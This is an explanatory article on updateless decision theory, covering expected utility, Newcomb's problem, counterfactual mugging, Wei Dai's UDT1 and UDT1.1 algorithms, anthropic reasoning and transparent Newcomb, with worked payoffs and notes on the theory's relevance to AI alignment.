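# Updateless decision theory: its mathematical foundations, its status, and its relevance to AI alignment

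## Decisions, predictors and policies

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even if a different act looks best in light of what it has just observed. A policy is a complete plan of what to do on every possible observation. Wei Dai (2009) proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on the web forum LessWrong, as an algorithm for an AI that can read its own source code. Much of the work since then has come from people concerned with AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. They have not agreed on a formal version of the theory.

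In most situations the advice makes no difference. The standard theory shows why, and which assumption must fail for the advice to matter.

### Expected utility, updating and policies

Decision theory is about how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. The agent has a set of available acts, a list of states the world might be in, and a probability for each state. Each act leads to an outcome in each state, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from the orthodox view that an agent should prefer the act with the highest expected utility.

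Suppose a walker has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Before she looks at any evidence, she gives rain a probability of 40%, which is her prior. She owns a barometer that reads low on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Carrying the umbrella is worth 7 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

Suppose the barometer reads low. To condition on that evidence, she discards every possibility in which it reads high and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. Out of 100 mornings, she expects 36 with rain and a low reading and 12 that are dry with a low reading, so the probability of rain given a low reading is 36/48, or 75%. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 7 and leaving it is worth 2.5. On a high reading, the probability of rain falls to 4/52, or about 8%, and leaving the umbrella is worth about 9.2, while carrying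 it is still worth 7. So she carries it on a low reading and leaves it on a high one.

She could also have decided in bed what to do for each possible reading. That plan would be a policy, a function that assigns an action to every possible observation. With two readings and two actions, there are four possible policies.

| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always carry | 7.00 |
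| Never carry | 6.00 |
| Carry only on a low reading | 8.16 |
| Carry only on a high reading | 4.84 |

The best policy by the prior prescribes, at each reading, exactly the act she would have chosen after updating on that reading. This is no accident of the numbers. Write π for a policy, x for an observation, s for the state of the world and u for utility. Then

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · E[ u(π(x), s) | x ]

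Each possible reading contributes one term to the sum, and the term for a low reading depends only on what she does on a low reading. She can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, which is what someone who looks at the reading before deciding does.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) gives the general form of this textbook result. A decision rule is a policy that maps data to actions, and the rule that is best under the prior remains best after Bayesian updating, except perhaps on data that had probability zero. The result requires that the agent have a single prior and be free to combine plans, following one rule on some data and another on the rest. An agent that holds several priors and guards against the worst of them will not, in general, want to keep to its original plan, even in an ordinary problem such as a drug trial.

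The most important assumption here is that the payoff function depends only on the state and the action actually performed, not on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose instead that the walker has a neighbour who is an excellent judge of character, and who offers lifts on wet mornings when the barometer reads low, but only to the sort of person who would carry an umbrella on a high reading too. If a lift adds 5 to her utility, "always carry" is now worth 7 + 0.36 × 5 = 8.8, more than the 8.16 of the previous best policy. But when she wakes to a high reading, carrying the umbrella is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 9.2, and she knows that no lift will be offered that morning. If she updates and then chooses, she leaves the umbrella at home. Her payoff on a low reading now depends on what she would do on a high one, so the expected utility no longer splits into terms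 that can be maximised separately for each reading, and choosing a policy in advance gives a different result from updating first.

### Newcomb's problem

Neighbours rarely predict that well, so the literature uses an idealized predictor, often called Omega, which is honest and highly accurate. Omega is best known from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Omega has already predicted the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. In the usual version, its predictions are right 99% of the time.

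| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But the same style of argument can lead to a bad decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the probability of passing as fixed when studying would raise it. An expected-utility calculation therefore needs the probability of each state *if the agent performs the act*, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what that "if" means.

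Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it to be ordinary conditional probability. The agent treats its own act as one more piece of evidence and picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had performed. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity to maximize as E[U | D = d, observations], where D is the decision and U the utility. With dollars standing in for utility:

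- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. With these payoffs, EDT assigns one-boxing the higher expected value whenever Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about, so the quantity becomes E[U | do(D = d), observations]. The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside, which removes the influence of its usual causes but keeps its effects. Omega has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes. Omega can follow this reasoning too, so CDT agents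 nearly always find the opaque box empty.

It would be natural to conclude that EDT is simply the better theory. Against that stands a family of medical cases, one of which Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, builds around chewing gum. A certain gene makes people like gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Gum itself protects a little: among carriers 89% of chewers die against 99% of abstainers, and among non-carriers 8% against 11%. Chewing is still bad news, since it suggests that one has the gene. On the usual reading an EDT agent abstains for this reason, and so gives up a real benefit to avoid a piece of evidence. (Some defenders of EDT reply that the agent would already have noticed its craving, so that the act itself would tell it nothing new. Applied to Newcomb's problem, the same defence leads to two-boxing.)

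*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. Unlike agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, an FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision computes. Everything that depends on that function changes along with the act, including an accurate prediction of it, but mere correlates such as a gene do not. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes, with the same expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and it chews the gum. The three theories agree when the act is correlated only with things it causes, which covers most of ordinary life.

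Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers get rich, but they usually reply that Omega has chosen to reward irrationality, and that the reward does not make one-boxing rational. Some add that a sensible person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting Omega, but that the act of leaving $1,000 behind would still be a mistake. Yudkowsky answers that Omega looks only at which boxes the agent will take, not at how the agent reasons, so someone who one-boxes by picking the first option in alphabetical order gets the million too. Philosophers still disagree. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

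Newcomb's problem is not enough to explain UDT. The agent observes nothing that bears on Omega's prediction before it chooses, so a policy is just an act and there is nothing to update on. The formulas for CDT and EDT both include a term for observations, and UDT differs from them in how it treats that term. MacDermott and colleagues, who treat FDT as choosing a whole decision rule, leave the term out of the FDT formula and call this omission "updatelessness".

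### Two kinds of consistency

The case for ignoring the slot starts from a human failing: people often discount the future hyperbolically. In a simple version, a reward's value is its amount divided by its delay. In the example from the Alignment Forum's entry on UDT, $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two weeks. If both rewards are a year further off, the $200 is clearly better, because an extra week hardly matters at that distance. So a person plans to wait for the $200, but their preference flips once the $100 is less than a week away. Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor for every week of delay, avoids this reversal because the two rewards compare the same way at any distance.

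An agent is dynamically consistent if it would never prefer to commit in advance to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. A hyperbolic discounter fails this test, and a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem appears to fail it too. If the CDT agent could commit itself before Omega makes the prediction, it would commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would cause Omega to put the million in the box. But if it first gets to choose after the prediction, it takes both boxes.

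It is debatable whether that deserves the same name. Yudkowsky grants that a causal decision theorist can resist the comparison, because the CDT agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout, and an early commitment has an effect that a late choice lacks. He therefore uses a broader notion, reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own decision procedure. CDT fails this test by its own reasoning. A CDT agent that expects to meet Omega next week and can rewrite its code today calculates that keeping CDT causes a payoff of $1,000 and that adding an exception for Newcomb's problem causes a payoff of $1,000,000, so it adds the exception.

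Reflective consistency can test rationality only if some problems are excluded. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, and that monitors your thoughts to check. Anyone would rewrite their decision procedure under that threat, but doing so would show nothing about whether the old one was rational. He therefore counts only problems in which the payoff depends on the agent's decision and not on the algorithm that produced it, a condition that Newcomb's problem meets. A critic can object, with some force, that Yudkowsky already thought one-boxing was right when he drew up this condition. But the prediction that a CDT agent would rewrite itself does not depend on the condition, and it is the part with practical consequences for anyone building a machine that can modify its own code.

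In an earlier consistency argument, the economist Peter Hammond concluded that only an agent that maximizes expected utility and conditions on its evidence can be sure of carrying out whichever plan looked best at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a defence of updating. Hammond's argument uses decision trees in which each path has its own outcome, regardless of what the agent would have done on branches it never reached, as in the umbrella problem without the neighbour. When a predictor is involved, an agent that wants to keep to its best plan may have to stop updating, or at least act as if it had.

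Philosophers call an agent a resolute chooser if it keeps to the strategy it judged best at the outset. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts what it will want later and plans around that, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The standard objection to resolute choice, which also applies to UDT, is that it seems to require an agent to act against its own preferences at the time of action, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

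The first of two questions is whether anyone can state the updateless idea mathematically. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) note that a deterministic program will take exactly one of its available acts, so comparing those acts requires specifying what would have happened if the program had done something it does not do. They knew of no satisfactory way to specify this. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares still described a closely related problem, how to discover what depends on a decision function's output, as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

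The second question is whether AI alignment needs such a theory. Soares and Fallenstein think it does, because tests cannot cover every situation a very capable system will meet, and its designers should understand why they can trust its way of deciding in the untested ones. MacDermott and colleagues add that other agents can copy or inspect an AI's code, which makes accurately predicting an AI much more realistic than accurately predicting a person. However, an agent that met Omega repeatedly might learn to one-box, in which case a good theory of learning could be more urgent.

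## Counterfactual mugging and the first updateless algorithms

Counterfactual mugging differs from Newcomb's problem in that the agent observes something useful before it chooses, and the observation makes the more profitable policy look like a pure loss. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), Omega appears and says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega will never return, and nothing else depends on the agent's answer.

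CDT and EDT agents condition on tails and refuse to pay, because paying would cost them $100 and bring in nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. A UDT agent pays because it chooses the policy with the higher expected value before the toss.

Nesov adds two conditions that rule out easy answers. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not have bound itself with a contract beforehand. Even if there are many branching worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so the agent cannot assume that another version of it is collecting the $10,000.

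Commenters on the post looked for an everyday equivalent. In one version, a lottery company comes to your house selling its last two tickets for $100 each, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you, and it loses. Several people thought you would owe Bob $100, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Another pointed out that you will go on living next to Bob, so paying him also helps preserve the friendship. Nesov's one-off deal with a stranger removes that reason, and many people are then no longer willing to pay.

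The argument for paying depends on the kind of agent you would like to be. If Omega had told you that it would have paid you $10,000 but had predicted you would refuse to pay, you would wish you were someone who pays. One commenter concludes that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X". The reply is that the two cases are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed and the person holding the $100 has lost the toss.

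A symmetric variant makes that reply harder to defend. Omega now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that would pay in both cases gains $9,900 however the coin lands. An agent that considers only the outcome it has seen refuses and gets nothing. So ignoring what one would have done if the coin had landed the other way can cost money for certain. I don't think it is confused to pay in this variant but refuse in the original, where an agent that pays really does end up $100 poorer. But an agent that takes this position would have agreed to give up the option to refuse if asked before the toss.

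How late an agent will still commit to paying depends on its decision theory. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a copy. A CDT agent will commit if asked before the scan, because its commitment then causes the copy to pay. After the scan it refuses, even if it has not yet seen the coin. An EDT agent typically treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, so it will commit at any point before it learns how the coin landed.

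The entry also notes a loophole that can lead CDT to pay. If Omega predicts by simulation, an agent that hears "tails" may itself be the simulation, running because the real coin came up heads. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the real agent's money, paying has a causal expected value of $4,950, so CDT pays. This reasoning fails if Omega predicts in some cruder way that doesn't create a simulated agent who could face the same uncertainty.

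### UDT1

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* turns the problem into a short computer program, in which the agent starts with a balance of $100. (Dai's program swaps the two sides of the coin; what follows keeps Nesov's.) With a perfect predictor, the balances at the end are these:

| | Tails: Omega asks for $100 | Heads: Omega pays if it predicted payment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
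| Refuse on tails | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The predictor does not have to be anywhere near perfect. Let p be the probability that Omega's prediction matches what the agent would do. A refuser then collects the $10,000 by mistake with probability 1 − p on heads, and the averages become

Pay: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p

Refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000(1 − p)) = 5,100 − 5,000p

Paying is better when 10,000p > 5,050, or when the predictor's accuracy p is above 50.5%. This threshold exceeds one half by the $100 cost divided by twice the $10,000 prize, and the same rule gives the 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem. A friend who predicts you correctly 51% of the time would be accurate enough. With a perfect predictor and a biased coin, paying is the better policy as long as the probability of tails is below 100/101, or about 99%.

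These calculations treat a dollar as a unit of utility. If utility is instead the logarithm of wealth, having no money has a utility of negative infinity, so a UDT agent with only $100 left refuses to pay. UDT specifies the point from which an agent should evaluate its options, but not which utility function it should have.

An agent running Dai's first algorithm, now known as UDT1, pays without needing any special rule for predictors. The agent is a program with source code S. It takes as input a bit string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other string Z.

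If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with input X receives Y. S's output also indirectly affects programs that never call S but call a different subroutine that always gives the same output. Omega's prediction is an example. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains S, possibly in several places.

The algorithm then works like this:

1. The programmers give S a list of programs P₁, P₂, … that it cares about, and a utility function over the ways in which all of them might run.
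2. S receives X.
3. For each possible output Y, a subroutine that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" assigns probabilities to the ways the programs might run if S returned Y on input X.
4. S computes the expected utility of each Y and returns the one with the highest.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, puts this into standard notation. Let E be a list of execution histories, one for each program, let U be the utility function, and let M be the mathematical intuition. Then

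EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

For every fixed X and Y, the values of M add up to one. In counterfactual mugging, X is "tails" and there are two programs, one for the run of the game where the coin lands tails and one for the run where it lands heads. S appears in the tails run, where Omega asks for the money. Its output also matters in the heads run, where Omega predicts what S would do on tails. If M puts all its weight on an accurate prediction, returning "pay" yields ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100, which is the $5,050 in the table.

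In Dai's version, both runs are on the list and the agent has preferences about both. The halves in that sum are part of the utility function and measure how much the agent cares about each run. Omega's announcement that the coin came up tails gives the agent no reason to care less about the heads run.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) uses the slogan "You're all your copies at once", at least until you learn which one you are. A reader objected in the comments that in counterfactual mugging the agent *has* learned which one it is, since Omega has told it about the coin. cousin_it replied that two places depend logically on the agent's current state. The computation "S on input tails" determines both what happens to the $100 in one run and what Omega predicts in the other, so the agent can't conclude from knowing its input that its choice affects only one run.

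### Prediction without updating

S never discards a possibility, but it still responds to evidence, because its input determines which programs its output can affect. A program that never calls S on input X, and does not otherwise depend on that output, runs identically whatever S returns. It adds the same constant to the expected utility of every option, so S can leave it out of the comparison.

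When the walker's barometer read low, conditioning gave her 7 for carrying the umbrella and 2.5 for leaving it. An updateless walker does not rescale the probabilities. She weights each outcome by its probability across all mornings, which gives 0.48 × 7 = 3.36 for carrying and 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 for leaving. These are the earlier figures multiplied by 0.48, the probability of a low reading, so the ranking is the same. On a high reading, the neighbour's offer of lifts changes the calculation. Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.48 × 10 = 4.8. Carrying it is worth 0.52 × 7 = 3.64, plus 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 for the lifts on other mornings, for a total of 5.44, so she carries it.

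Dai's own example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the program receives the list of colours so far and must state a probability q that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, so a confident mistake lowers the score a lot. The goal is to maximize the program's average score over all 10! = 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out.

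Suppose the first two balls were red. A Bayesian conditions on this and notes that three of the eight remaining balls are red, so q should be 3/8. S has no such step. Of all the orders, 806,400 begin with two reds, and only in those does the program call S with the input "red, red". The next ball is red in 302,400 of them and white in 504,000. S therefore looks for the q that maximizes

302,400 · log₂ q + 504,000 · log₂(1 − q)

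Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 302,400/806,400 = 3/8. The sum over every order gives the Bayesian answer because the irrelevant orders cancel.

In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then three whites. The predictions begin at 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375 and drop to zero once the red balls are gone, and the total score is about −7.98. Any other order would give the same total, because all 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely and the probabilities that S gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252. Answering 0.5 every time would score −10.

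### Two copies who must disagree

In February 2010 Dai reported a flaw and illustrated it with a problem in which Omega tells the agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

UDT1 evaluates outputs only for the input it has received. Copy 1 therefore considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2, which runs the same code on a different input. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and copy 1 expects $0 from either letter. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and copy 1 expects $10 from either letter. In that case it has to break the tie, for example by choosing A. Copy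 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing. Two people who had met beforehand could easily have agreed to choose different letters.

Dai's remedy was to let the agent choose a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. There are four:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they go through the mappings in the same order and break the tie the same way, for instance by taking the first. Each copy then looks up its own number in that mapping, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

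This is UDT1.1. In McAllister's notation, f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and M now gives the probability of a list of histories if the agent implements f:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest value and, on input X, returns f*(X). Calculating f* doesn't require X, so an agent that stores f* can do its expected-utility calculations once and then look up the output for each input. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* had come close to this in 2009 by proposing that S return whatever its creator would have written for X in a giant table of the best outputs for every input.

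UDT1 can succeed on this problem if M is well chosen. Suppose that under M, copy 1 answers A whatever copy 2 does, and copy 2 answers B whatever copy 1 does. Copy 1 then picks A, copy 2 picks B, and each gets $10. McAllister's definition allows such an M, since it requires only that M be a probability distribution for each input and output. But whoever wrote this M had to solve the coordination problem first, which the algorithm was supposed to do for them.

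The weakness is easier to see in a variant from LessWrong's entry, because the agent has no tie to break. The agent sees a coin land and chooses between $10 and $20. Someone simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. Let r be the probability the agent assigns to the simulated choice being $10, and suppose it thinks its own choice has no bearing on r. Choosing $10 then has an expected value of 10r dollars and choosing $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − r) dollars, so a UDT1 agent takes the $10 whenever r is above two thirds. A UDT1.1 agent compares mappings from coin results to choices and always takes the $20.

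*UDT1.01* (2024), the opening post of a series on making UDT computable, describes the failure in terms of game theory. The versions of an agent in different situations are like players with the same utility function. They can still reach a Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another set of choices, because no player gains by changing only their own choice. "Both take $10" is an example. UDT1 improves one player's move at a time, while UDT1.1 picks the best combination of moves.

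The improvement makes UDT1.1 require too much computation to run as written. For an agent that sees one of two observations at each step and has two actions, ten steps involve 1,023 possible histories at which it must act, and so 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308. UDT1.1 could still define the right answer, as perfect play defines the right move in chess, provided that its ingredients are themselves defined.

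### Updateless, but evidential or functional?

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories on two axes, and "updateless" specifies only one of them. The first axis is whether the agent conditions on its observations and picks an act (updateful) or picks a decision rule without conditioning (updateless). The second is what the agent counts as depending on its choice, which is where EDT, CDT and FDT differ.

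This gives six theories. Counterfactual mugging separates them along the first axis, and a twin prisoner's dilemma separates them along the second. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the twin version, the players have identical source code. The last column gives MacDermott and colleagues' verdicts. The counterfactual mugging column comes from applying their formulas to an Omega that predicts by examining the agent's decision rule.

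| Theory | Counterfactual mugging | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | refuse | cooperate |
| CDT | refuse | defect |
| Updateful FDT | refuse | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | pay | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | pay | defect |
| FDT | pay | cooperate |

An agent using updateless CDT pays Omega because the prediction is a physical effect of the agent's decision rule. The agent defects against its twin because, in a physical model, changing one player's rule does not change the other's.

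MacDermott and colleagues add that to follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, an agent must both choose a policy and leave the observation out of the calculation. If it conditioned on tails and then compared policies, it would find that "pay on tails" costs $100 and "refuse on tails" costs nothing, so it would refuse.

UDT is clearly updateless, but whether it belongs with EDT or FDT is disputed. LessWrong's entry groups it with EDT and quotes Soares's recollection that Dai hoped conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution would be enough, without FDT's causal graphs. MacDermott and colleagues agree that Dai meant UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to group it with FDT because it seems to give different answers from updateless EDT in medical cases like the chewing gum problem.

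*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) explains why it might, using the example of a lesion that makes people smoke. The lesion can influence the choice only by determining part of the agent's source code in advance. But UDT treats all of that code as the agent's to decide, so the supposed correlation between lesion and choice disappears and the agent smokes. One reader thought that recasting the problem to get the right answer looked like cheating. I think the complaint is fair, because an agent whose code a gene had influenced would be wrong to assume otherwise. MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless EDT and FDT disagree only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, and they consider updateless EDT probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

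### What the algorithms take as given

McAllister's formula uses two functions, M and U, and Dai supplied neither. Most of the later difficulties with UDT come from one or the other.

M must assign a probability to each course of events, given that the agent implements a particular mapping. For mappings the agent does not implement, this is the difficulty Soares and Fallenstein raised about acts a program never takes. Dai called reasoning under this sort of logical uncertainty an open problem and used expected utility as a placeholder until someone solves it. McAllister explicitly leaves M's inner workings out of the formalism. According to LessWrong's entry, the agent must also be uncertain about itself, and its guesses about its own behaviour affect the calculation that determines that behaviour. Omega can make the problem harder by using a digit of π as its coin. Later researchers tried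 replacing M with a search for proofs.

The agent also needs a prior, which may enter through M or, as in Dai's coin example, through the weights in U. For toy problems, one can just assume a fair coin. For a real agent, Dai suggested considering every mathematical structure, since nothing rules out that all of them exist. cousin_it regards the prior as separate from UDT itself and thinks UDT can use any prior. That makes UDT more flexible, but it also means that UDT gives no definite recommendations until someone chooses a prior.

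A commenter on Nesov's post showed how much the case for paying depends on the prior by introducing No-mega, which is as honest and accurate as Omega but pays $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega and nothing to agents that would pay. Let n be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, with Omega the only alternative. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − n) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth n × $10,000, so paying is better only if n is below about 33%. Another commenter replied that once Omega has appeared, the probability of Omega is practically one. A UDT agent can't use that answer, because it must weigh No-mega by its prior probability even after Omega has appeared. Beings who reward payers may well be more common than beings who punish them, since lenders and trading partners do something similar, but that belief comes from knowledge of the world and must already be in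 the prior.

UDT also assumes that S knows its own source code and its input as exact strings, so which other programs depend on its output is at least a well-defined mathematical question. People have no such description of themselves. Someone who wonders whether a stranger's decision is correlated with their own can only guess, and UDT gives them no method for improving the guess. An AI is better placed, though it could have the code of a large program and still know little about what that code implies.

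Finally, someone has to specify U. Dai listed how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs as a second open problem, alongside logical uncertainty. The formula also cannot represent one familiar kind of preference.

### Selfishness and the origin of the theory

The utility function in UDT takes a list of complete histories and returns a number. Nothing in the list marks one of the people in those histories as "me", so the theory cannot represent indexical values, which are preferences that can be stated only with words like "I", "here" or "now".

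Suppose Omega copies you into two rooms, and each copy can press a button that gives its own room $10 and takes $30 from the other. If each copy cares only about the money in its own room, both press and each loses $20. Before learning its room number, each would have wanted neither to press. Learning the number changes what the copy wants, so indexical values are not reflectively consistent. A selfish agent that expected to be copied would rewrite itself to care about both rooms. A UDT agent can value room 1 above room 2, but it must have the same preference whichever room it wakes in.

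In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) compares selfish copies to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their beliefs are identically worded, but they want opposite things. Most people seem to have such values to some degree. Dai considers what they should do about these values an unsolved problem, because falling back on CDT would bring back the incentive to self-modify.

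UDT excludes such values because Dai was originally trying to understand anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to conclude from the fact that one exists and is observing something. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* traces precursors of the theory to two mailing-list posts, from 1999 and 2006, well before Nesov's problem.

The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to tails? Under the self-sampling assumption, as Armstrong sets it out, she learns nothing by waking, so she should answer 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if someone had picked her at random from all the possible awakenings, so she should answer 2/3.

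Armstrong's theory, which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT, sets the question aside. Suppose that at each awakening someone offers to sell her, for x dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She chooses a policy using the probabilities she held on Sunday. If she adds up the gains of all her awakenings, buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, and she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, buying is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, and she should buy only below 1/2. These price limits equal the two rival probabilities of tails, but here the difference between them comes from how she values her other selves.

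Dai gave a similar argument in 2009 with larger numbers. Suppose that two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many people in our position as the other. An experiment costing a dollar would tell them apart, and skipping it would be deadly if the smaller universe is real. Anthropic reasoning of the 2/3 kind implies that the larger universe is nearly certain and the experiment is a waste of money. A UDT agent instead considers that running the experiment costs a trillion people a dollar each in the larger universe for every life it saves in the smaller one, and whether that trade is acceptable is an ethical question.

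Dai has since come to doubt that this solves the problem. It may only sidestep it, since treating approaches to anthropic reasoning as preferences leaves open where those preferences come from. Few people have a settled view on whether to sum or average over their own copies, and someone who asks what to expect after being copied does not seem to be asking what they value.

Critics add that a person who went through many copying experiments and kept notes would find some frequency in them, and that this frequency seems to be a fact. Armstrong replies that the frequency depends on whether one counts awakenings or experiments. If Sleeping Beauty guesses "tails" every time, she is right in two thirds of her awakenings and in half of the experiments, and no further fact makes one of these the real success rate. This seems right for an onlooker who has all the notes. It is less satisfying for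 the person about to go to sleep, who will wake with only one notebook and wants to know what to expect in it.

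## Transparent Newcomb: whether the best policy settles the right act

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays the $100 ends up poorer in the actual world. In transparent Newcomb, the policy that UDT recommends nearly always makes the agent richer in the actual world, but following it requires the agent to leave behind money it can see.

The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. Both are open. Before the agent arrived, Omega filled the large box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full. Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time, as before.

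Suppose the large box is full. A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for leaving the small one, and takes both. An EDT agent one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because its act is evidence about what the closed box contains. In the transparent version it can see the contents, so its act is no further evidence about them, and it takes both boxes too. If the large box is empty, both agents take the $1,000.

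A UDT agent compares four policies by the prior:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $990,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | $990,010 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take the small box | $11,000 |

It follows the second policy, so it leaves the small box only when the large one is full. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this "may look strange, but it works".

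Of 100 UDT agents, about 99 receive $1,000,000 and one receives $1,000. Of 100 CDT or EDT agents, about 99 receive $1,000 and one receives $1,001,000. Among agents who saw a full box, those who took both boxes are $1,000 richer than those who took one. Among agents who saw an empty box, everyone has $1,000. So given what an agent has seen, taking both boxes is never worse, yet agents that always take both average $979,010 less than UDT agents. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about which comparison an agent should use to decide what to do.

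The puzzle is older than UDT. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, recounts how Allan Gibbard and William Harper used a version of it to defend CDT against the objection "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" EDT agents also end up poor in this problem, so the objection doesn't favor EDT over CDT. Meacham adds that an EDT agent choosing a decision rule before it saw the boxes would pick one that leaves the small box. EDT is therefore reflectively inconsistent here, as CDT is in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

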